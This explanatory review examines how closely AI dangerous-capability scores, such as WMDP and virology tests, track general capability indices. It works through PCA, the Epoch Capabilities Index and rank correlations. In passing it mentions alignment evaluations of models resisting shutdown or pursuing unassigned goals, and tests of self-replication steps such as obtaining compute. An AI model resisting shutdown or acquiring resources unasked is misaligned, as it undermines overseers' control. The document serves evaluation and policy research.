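# How closely dangerous-capability scores track general AI capability

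## What is being compared, and why it matters

Developers of large AI models and some government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. The main concerns are help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and long periods of independent action with no person in charge. The same models are also given dozens of ordinary tests in mathematics, programming and science, and some organisations combine each model's results into a single number, called a general capability index. If the two kinds of score rise closely together, a regulator can estimate much of a model's hazard from its general score. Otherwise, the hazard needs a separate test.

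A good deal of policy relies on the hazard tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) call them a key component of companies' safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Capability and propensity

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation, a distinction that later work has kept. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, whatever it is inclined to do. An alignment evaluation tests the model's propensity to apply such abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. As a rule of thumb, the paper advises developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities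 would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment.

A model's propensity to use dangerous capabilities may track its general capability much less closely than the dangerous capabilities themselves do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use such capabilities, reports only a weak correlation between that choice and general capability. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, had a very high general rating but a much lower propensity than most of the models rated above it.

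It is hard to design a test that separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. Testers see only performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a model with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate will probably do badly at a persuasion task. Someone who treats that result as a measure of ability alone will underrate the model. Refusals cause the same error in biology and cyber tests.

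Definitions of dangerous capability also vary. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly enough to include how well a model resists a persistent adversary. The paper scores 12 commercial models on hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, resistance to such an adversary, and how usable the harmful content was once a model complied. The three scores agreed only weakly to moderately, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result is reason enough not to use a knowledge score as a measure of overall risk.

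### Three domains

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code requires providers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) notes that evaluation of manipulation is still at an early stage. There are more scores to compare with general capability in biology, cyber and autonomy.

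In biology, the concern is that a model could supply the knowledge and laboratory guidance that a would-be attacker lacks. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is widely used. Each question describes a problem with a virology laboratory procedure, often with an image, and the model has to find what went wrong. The question writers aimed for questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

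Shevlane and colleagues' definition of cyber-offence covers finding vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them, and making good decisions inside a compromised network while evading detection. The usual entry-level test is the capture-the-flag task, borrowed from security training. The tester hides text behind a security flaw, and the model succeeds if it recovers the text. Harder tests require a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of the program. The most elaborate tests put the model in a simulated network, where it has to move from machine to machine towards a target.

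Autonomy covers abilities that a system would need to operate without people. One is persistence, which evaluators express as a time horizon: the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Another is AI research, such as building new models or improving existing ones. A third is self-replication, which the UK AI Security Institute tests by breaking it into component tasks, such as obtaining computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old models, did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results on the other tasks.

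### From multiple choice to trials with people

Within each domain, test formats differ in how much of the path to harm they cover, and multiple-choice tests cover the least. The best-known multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg think many of its questions resemble a science quiz, perhaps because its makers wanted a tool for testing techniques that remove hazardous knowledge from models. A model may also pick the right answer from the options without being able to produce it. ProtocolQA, part of a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench, covers a little more. The model has to find errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg object that a real attacker could consult the correct protocol. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI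 has used a version without answer options, so two scores under the name ProtocolQA may come from rather different tests.

Questions that specialists write from experience, as in the virology test, cover practical know-how that textbooks omit. But they test only advice, which nobody has to carry out, so the score doesn't measure manual skill at the bench or access to a laboratory, the two obstacles that sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons emphasise most. Ho and Berg think the sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists do not rank it far above the other bottlenecks.

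Agent tasks give the model tools and let it act over many steps, usually in a sealed computing environment, and the score depends on the outcome. They therefore also test planning and recovery from mistakes, but they don't measure how well a model and a person work together. A model may stall at a step that any human could complete, and the benchmark will record a failure even though a real attacker would have fixed the problem in a minute. Bengio and colleagues describe this as one way cyber benchmarks understate risk. Leaked test questions in the training data, by contrast, inflate scores.

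Uplift studies, which are trials with people, measure that collaboration directly. One group attempts a task with the model and another with the internet alone, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. Early trials on biological weapons found little or no uplift, but their samples were small and their participants possibly unrepresentative. A later trial, which Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4, found substantial uplift. These were largely written exercises. Because the real task would be illegal and unsafe, researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Even a full laboratory trial could exaggerate the danger if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, or understate it if participants have less time and determination than an attacker would.

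Measuring a correlation with general capability requires scores from many models on the same test. In practice only question benchmarks provide these, so most of the statistical evidence comes from the format that least resembles an actual attack. Ho and Berg call question benchmarks the only type of evaluation that readers can easily compare across developers and over time. These benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Nobody outside the companies could tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have fared in Anthropic's uplift trial, although the two firms' models were about equally capable in general.

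### Compute, general indices and saturation

Governments adopted training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a proxy for general capability before good indices existed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the code said this threshold may have been suitable when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but they doubted it would remain so. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computation when it answers, which training compute doesn't include.

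A general index is built from benchmark results instead. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a suitable combination of scores can place them all on one scale. The index reflects gains from better methods as well as from bigger training runs, but it does not measure abilities that its benchmarks leave out.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that the test no longer separates them. This happened quickly in biology. By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, and of the three most common tests, they considered only the virology test still informative.

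### Rank correlation, worked by hand

Most comparisons between the two kinds of score come down to a correlation coefficient, and two versions are common. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation discards the scores, keeps the ranks, and measures how far the two tests put models in the same order. Both run from -1 to 1. Take five imaginary models with these results:

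| Model | General index | Hazard score (%) | General rank | Hazard rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 120 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 130 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 140 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 150 | 70 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With n models and no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here S is 2 and n is 5, which gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

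Pearson correlation uses each model's distance from the average on both scores. The average index is 130 and the average hazard score is 20, so model E is 20 above average on the index and 50 above average on the hazard score. Multiplying the two distances for each model and adding the products gives 1,350. The squared distances sum to 1,000 for the index and 3,154 for the hazard score. Dividing 1,350 by the square root of 1,000 × 3,154, about 1,776, gives 0.76. Pearson is lower because the hazard score barely changes and then rises sharply, so the points don't fit a straight line well, even though the models rank in nearly the same order on both scores.

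A correlation across only five models is weak evidence, however. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and five of those orders give a Spearman value of 0.90 or more, so a value that high would occur by chance one time in 24.

Saturation also distorts the coefficient. Suppose the same five models scored 60, 80, 95, 94 and 93 on an easier test. The top three scores are nearly equal, but their ranks are now reversed, which raises S to 8 and lowers the coefficient to 0.60. Gaps of one percentage point, which could easily be noise, have removed much of the apparent agreement.

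Neither coefficient depends on the level of the scores, but a safety threshold does. Adding 20 points to every hazard score in the table would change neither coefficient. Jin and colleagues checked an AI model's grading of other models' answers against that of three human experts. The grader roughly kept the experts' order, with Spearman values of 0.78 for resistance to manipulation and 0.63 for harmful content, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points too high on a 100-point scale. They therefore use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

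### What depends on the answer

A close relation would be most immediately useful for early warning, because hazard tests are expensive and done inconsistently. Ho and Berg examined eight developers in mid-2025 and, as far as they knew, four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk. For these developers' models, a general score may be an outsider's best indication of the risk. Vanschoren, writing for the European Commission's research service, proposes formalizing this use of general scores, so that only models above a capability threshold, or those meant for high-risk uses, would undergo the more expensive safety tests.

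The scheme depends on hazards not appearing below the threshold. Vanschoren himself warns that they might, since a general reasoning benchmark may not reveal that a model can assemble dangerous biological information. This could happen even if the correlation were high. In the table above, a straight line through models A to D predicts a hazard score of about 12.5 for model E, but its actual score is 70. Anyone relying on the general index would have ranked E correctly but greatly underestimated how dangerous it was.

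Testing for the hazard directly also has limits. Ho and Berg consider a low score on the biology benchmarks good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability. By adding supporting software, outside groups have reportedly drawn more cyber skill from some models than the pre-release tests had found.

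Developers care about the relation for a different reason. They want a model that is excellent at research but poor at dangerous tasks, and a very tight link between the two scores would suggest that ordinary progress does not produce one. There is reason to expect such a link, because defenders and attackers use the same skill to find software flaws, and much of the biology that is open to misuse also serves medicine. But developers can remove hazardous material from training data, and Bengio and colleagues report that this works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Developers could plausibly leave out a body of virology, but it is much harder to see what they would remove from a programming assistant's training data to leave it unable to write an exploit.

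How closely scores track general capability may therefore differ by domain, and so may the case for separate measurement. Occasional checks could be enough in a domain where the two track closely, provided the checks include the newest models. Each new model needs its own tests in a domain where models of equal general ability score very differently, or where scores jump as they do between D and E.

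## How many benchmark scores become one number

To measure how closely a hazard score tracks general capability, researchers first need a number for general capability. They mostly get it in one of two ways. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which models differ most. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Both methods leave some of the variation in scores unexplained. That variation could reflect a hazardous skill, so it matters how large it is and whether it has any pattern.

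### Principal component analysis, step by step

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Krakauer (2026) describes the steps in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The analyst first standardises every column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would dominate the result. The analyst then computes the correlation between every pair of columns.

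The first principal component (PC1) is the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the weighted sum of standardised scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. The weights are the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the variance of the weighted sum is the matching eigenvalue. Each model's weighted sum, called its projection onto PC1, is its general score. A second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with PC1, and further components follow until no variance remains.

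Suppose mathematics and programming scores correlate at 0.8 across a group of models, and each correlates at 0.5 with image-understanding scores. The table shows the resulting weights and the standardised scores of two imaginary models, P and Q.

| Test | Weight in PC1 | Weight in second component | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Programming | 0.61 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
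| Images | 0.50 | −0.86 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

PC1 accounts for 2.21 of the three columns' total variance of 3, or 74%, and the second component accounts for 0.59, or 20%. P and Q have the same general score, about 1.2, but they score 0.7 and −0.7 on the second component because P is better at mathematics and programming and Q is better with images. If a hazard depended mainly on programming, P would be the more dangerous model, but the general score would not show this difference.

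Analysts usually report PC1's share of the total variance, but the share means little without the number of benchmarks. If every pair among K benchmarks correlates at r, and r is not negative, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Two unrelated benchmarks therefore give 50%, while forty benchmarks need pairwise correlations of nearly 0.5 to reach the same figure. The share also equals the average squared correlation between the benchmarks and PC1, so when the share is 50%, a typical benchmark correlates with PC1 at about 0.7. A hazard test with that correlation would be as closely tied to PC1 as a typical benchmark in the collection.

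Random data also have a largest component, because some columns will correlate by chance. Parallel analysis, developed by the psychologist John Horn, estimates how large a component chance alone would produce. The analyst creates many tables of the same size with unrelated columns, for example by shuffling each column separately, and runs the same analysis on each table. A component in the real data counts only if it is clearly larger than the component of the same rank in the random tables. A cruder rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1, which is the variance of a single standardised benchmark.

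Krakauer applied the method to five well-known benchmarks and the 19 models that had scores on all of them. PC1 explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human test batteries. But the models ranged from Llama 2 to the first reasoning models, and a group that mixes old and new systems will show a strong general component almost regardless of what the benchmarks measure.

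### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, but benchmark tables are mostly empty. Developers stop running old tests once models score near the maximum, and few people run new tests on old models. Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks had scores in only 42% of its cells.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this problem. It is the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and according to Epoch AI's *Overview* it combines 41 benchmarks. It rests on one equation, which item response theorists use for students and exam questions:

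predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. As C rises above D, the score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve, which is steeper when a is larger. A model needs to gain about 2.77/a points of capability to move from 20% to 80%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

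| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Predicted score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep slope on a benchmark makes steady progress look sudden. In the previous section's imaginary example, the hazard score rose from 12% to 70% while the general index rose by ten points. A benchmark with a slope of about 0.28 would produce that jump with no change in the pace of general progress. Difficulty affects raw scores just as strongly. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, with an index of 142. The model scored 78% on a mock school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, which has far harder problems.

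The index can compare models that never took the same test, provided other models link the tests. Suppose an old and a new benchmark each have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the old and 27% on the new. By the equation, its capability is 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. If a second model takes only the old benchmark, a third takes only the new one, and both score 50%, then the third model is 20 points more capable than the second. In practice the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy, so linking benchmarks reliably takes many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

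The equation alone does not fix the scale. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 140 is meaningful only as a position between those two models.

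Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, a critical essay on such scales, disputes this. It points out that the roughly straight line of the ECI and the exponential curve of time horizons are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis, and it questions whether either truly measures capability. The objection matters for some comparisons with hazard scores, because such a transformation changes Pearson correlations and residuals (the gaps between a model's actual and predicted scores) but not rank correlations.

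### What the Bayesian fit changed

The original method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. A model's published index is the average of its plausible capability values, reported with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores define the scale, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

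The new fit also assumes that scores vary most around 50% and less towards 0% and 100%, where they have little room to move, and it lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. Ho and colleagues included any model with at least four benchmark scores, but a model now needs at least four between 10% and 90%. Scores near the ends of the curve carry little information about capability. In the toy model in the online essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine the index to within about 0.75 points, and a score of 95% only to within about 4.

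The index is fitted only to benchmark scores, not to release dates or training compute, so any relation between it and either of those is a finding rather than an assumption. The result does depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, which inflates the index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 of them and return to the older fitting method to build a separate cyber index.

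One number per model captures much of the variation in scores on the benchmarks included in the fit. Ho and colleagues used their fitted values to predict each model's score on each benchmark. The predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The fit had already used these scores, so a test on new models would give lower figures.

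### What is left after general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. Epoch kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used the best result when a model had several reasoning settings. Many scores were still missing. To fill them in, Epoch first applied a logit transformation, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. It then averaged the five most similar models' scores on the missing benchmark, giving closer models more weight.

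The first principal component (PC1) accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The largest weight was 0.30, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other leading weights lay between 0.19 and 0.29, so no single test dominated. In a parallel analysis, PC1 was clearly larger than random data would produce, the second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than random data would produce.

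The borderline component is still easy to interpret. Its large positive weights are on tests in which a model acts as an agent: office work in a simulated company, operating a computer, and building factories in the game Factorio. Its large negative weights are on video understanding, a visual physics test and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, hence the name "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so the component is not another measure of general capability.

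Filling in missing scores probably enlarges PC1, because each filled-in score comes from models that performed similarly on other benchmarks and so will rarely break the general pattern. It may also enlarge the Claude component, if the nearest neighbours of a Claude model are mostly other Claude models. But Ho and colleagues, whose method fills no gaps, saw the same tendency in their residuals. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software faults, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires working with images. Google's Gemini models tended the other way. The two analyses use nearly the same scores, so their agreement is more a check on the method than a second piece of evidence.

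### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a single component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work to improve, but the scores still rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers fund all of the work. AlphaGo fits the contingent picture because it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep one because training on ordinary web text let them overtake specialised systems at many language tasks.

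Psychologists have had the same argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that scores on very different mental tests correlate. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical fact that one component dominates, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Evidence for the first does not prove that the second exists. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of smaller processes. Something similar could be true of AI models, which would be a middle case between Epoch's two worlds.

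If the deep explanation is right, a developer that builds a better programming assistant also gets a model that is better at diagnosing failed virology experiments. Developers could then use the general index to anticipate even hazards that nobody had thought to test, but they would find it difficult to hold back one hazardous skill without weakening the whole model.

If the contingent explanation is right, a hazardous skill improves only when developers train for it or something close to it. Cyber skill would probably keep pace with general capability, since customers pay for programming, while skill with dangerous pathogens might fall behind. Past correlations would then reflect what developers had chosen to work on, and a company could break them by releasing one model trained heavily on security tasks. Thomson's version implies that scores on a hazard test will follow the general index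 to the extent that both depend on the same smaller skills, which researchers could examine task by task.

Epoch regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though such data might also improve performance on other tasks. Epoch suggests that a better test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether it still follows general capability. Hazard tests are natural candidates because few customers ask for the skills they measure. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

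### Analyses with more than one factor

A more direct approach is to specify several possible structures and compare how well they predict the data. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) did this with answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on six benchmarks. It fitted each structure to part of the data and tested the predictions on held-out answers. AUC is the probability that a structure gives a correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than it gives a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, and lower is better.

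| Structure | AUC | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.77 | 0.04 |

A single general factor fits the data well. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark, which makes what is called a bifactor model, fits better and gives the smallest average error on held-out answers. The most flexible structure reproduces the correlations best but predicts poorly, a typical sign of overfitting. The bifactor model does better than the general factor alone because each benchmark has a systematic part that general ability does not explain. That part may not be a skill, since it could come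 from the format of the questions or from near-duplicate questions within a benchmark. Many of the 4,000 models are also modified copies of a small number of originals, so the sample has far fewer than 4,000 independent models.

Kearns (2025) questions the general factor itself in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Using results from the same leaderboard, Kearns argues that the dominant factor largely reflects the number of parameters in a model. The psychologists' methods don't account for this number because human test-takers have no equivalent. His alternative method treats size as an influence on several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, and it allows for measurement error. The dominant factor then disappears, and the estimated capabilities predict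 results on unseen tasks more accurately than those from a rival method based on principal components.

If Kearns is right, much of what looks like one deep ability is just bigger models doing better at nearly everything. As long as developers keep building larger models, hazards would rise much as they would if there were one deep ability. But the general factor would be much less useful for judging which of two models of the same size was more dangerous. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variation in scores to size, so models of the same size could still differ considerably. Both studies cover open models, most of them well short of the frontier, and their results may not hold for the systems that worry regulators most.

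Krakauer's data include leading commercial models, which he divides by period. On four benchmarks, the first principal component (PC1) explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that a second factor has appeared, which separates models good at long chains of reasoning from models with broad recall. The evidence is very limited because the latest group contains only four models. With so few, at most three components can have any variance, and a second eigenvalue above 1 can easily arise by chance. Krakauer says the result cannot be confirmed statistically.

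*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) covers a larger group of recent models but only two benchmarks. Across 34 models from ten developers, scores on SWE-bench Verified (programming) and GPQA Diamond (science) correlated at 0.72, so each accounts for about half the variation in the other. A model's programming score predicted its science score only to within about 16 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. On average, Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on science than their programming scores predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower, which is consistent with Epoch's description of Claude as a programming specialist. Each additional point in programming went with 1.15 more points in science among Google's models and 0.23 among DeepSeek's, though no developer contributed more than ten models.

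These profiles change. DeepSeek moved from 11.2 points above the line to 4.7 below it over four releases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, while Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above it. Amin reads DeepSeek's shift as a lasting change in early training and Anthropic's swings as the effect of later, reversible tuning, but public scores aren't enough to distinguish those causes, and most of the scores came from the developers themselves. The cause is clearer for GPT-5.4, which rose 7.8 points relative to the line when it had more computation for each answer, without any retraining. That change is larger than Google's or Anthropic's average deviation, so part of what looks like a developer's speciality may come from the settings used to test its models.

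## Hazardous-knowledge tests against general capability and compute

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study to measure how closely hazardous knowledge follows general capability, though this was not its main aim. Ren and colleagues suspected that many safety benchmarks simply give higher scores to more capable models, which would let companies present ordinary progress as progress in safety. To find out which benchmarks did this, they correlated scores on a long list of them with general capability and training compute across dozens of models. The list included WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

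### What WMDP measures

WMDP has 3,668 questions with four options each, and more than half (1,987) concern cybersecurity. Specialists wrote the questions by first working out how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack, then asking what the attacker would need to know (Li, Pan et al., 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The biology questions cover subjects such as the reconstruction of viruses and the history of bioweapons. Many of the cybersecurity questions require the model to read program code or network traffic. The chemistry questions cover steps from buying materials to deploying a weapon, though 127 of the 408 test general knowledge of the substances.

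The WMDP questions are not meant to be dangerous in themselves. Their writers looked for knowledge that leads to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it, and removed anything that experts considered sensitive. WMDP is therefore a proxy, and its value depends on whether models that know the related material also know the dangerous material. Li and colleagues checked this by testing two open models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. The scores were close to those on the public questions, both before and after a procedure that removes hazardous knowledge from the models. The check is encouraging but small, and both sets of questions came from the same project.

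Like Ho and Berg, Li and colleagues do not treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

Li and colleagues' own results already show hints of a link between WMDP scores and general capability. The table shows the percentage of correct WMDP answers beside the score on MMLU, a general exam covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Guessing would give 25% on all four tests.

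| Model | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 58.1 | 63.7 | 45.8 | 44.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.2 | 74.8 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| Yi 34B | 72.6 | 75.3 | 58.6 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 64.7 | 55.3 |

In biology and chemistry, the four models rank in the same order as on MMLU, and in cyber only Mixtral and Yi swap places. But with only four models, the orders could easily match by chance.

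### The 2024 measurement

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models and 27 base models. Base models are only pretrained to predict text, while chat models are trained further to follow instructions. They calculated each model's general score from twelve benchmarks. Four test common sense, three test exam knowledge (MMLU, a medical exam called MedQA and a school science test), four test logic or mathematics, and one asks for the missing last word of a passage. The first principal component (PC1) explained 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The chat models' general scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the general score and each safety benchmark.

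Ren and colleagues had a training compute figure for 21 of the 26 chat models. They used public figures where these existed. Otherwise they multiplied the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and by 6, since each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per token. Meta trained Llama-2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama-3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters but was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The two models had nearly the same general capability score, 1.21 and 1.10, so for this pair compute was a much better guide than size.

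The correlations with WMDP were as follows.

| WMDP subject | General score, chat models | General score, base models | Training compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −92.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −90.8% | −83.0% |
| Cyber | −86.0% | −88.4% | −85.7% |

The minus signs appear because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher means safer. A model that answers more WMDP questions correctly is less safe, so they inverted its score, which changes the sign of a Spearman correlation but not its size. The first figure in the table therefore means that WMDP biology accuracy and general capability correlate at 0.875. Ren and colleagues concluded that WMDP is hard to misuse for publicity because a company that merely builds a more capable model will see its WMDP safety score fall.

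Among chat models, WMDP tracks general capability about as closely as a typical general benchmark does. Its three subjects correlate with the combined general-capability score at between 81% and 88%. The twelve general benchmarks that make up that score correlate with it at 83% on average, ranging from 61.5% for MATH, a set of competition problems, to 89.7% for MedQA. The twelve have a slight advantage in this comparison because each is part of the score. The paper also reports that the general benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. That figure is a less fair comparison for WMDP because it relates single tests, each with its own noise, whereas combining twelve tests cancels out much of their noise.

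The same method gave quite different results for other safety tests. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) had correlations with general capability of between −28% and −43%. For the main bias tests, the correlations ranged from −37% to 33%. *PropensityBench*, as described earlier, found a weak correlation of about 0.10. A wide mix of models therefore does not raise every correlation, although it favours tests on which bigger models do better.

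The figures are also imprecise because they come from only 26 models. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.73 to 0.94 for biology and 0.61 to 0.91 for chemistry, so the data give no good reason to rank the three subjects by how closely they follow general capability. These intervals are too narrow, because the approximation assumes the models are unrelated and eight of them belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5.

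### Shared content, small models and the ability to act

Part of the correlation could come from similarities in format and content between WMDP and the general benchmarks. Eight of the twelve general benchmarks are multiple choice, like WMDP. MMLU has sections on virology and computer security, and MedQA draws on some of the same biology. Li and colleagues showed the extent of the overlap in content by removing hazardous biology and cyber knowledge from Yi 34B. The model's score on MMLU's virology section fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing, and its computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. Its college biology score fell by only about five points.

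Still, those sections are a small part of MMLU, Yi's overall MMLU score fell by just two points, and MMLU is only one of the twelve benchmarks in the general score. The compute column is better evidence that shared content matters little, because compute contains no test questions yet correlates with WMDP about as strongly as the general score does. The multiple-choice format may still explain some of the rise with compute, since very small models often handle the format badly, whatever they know.

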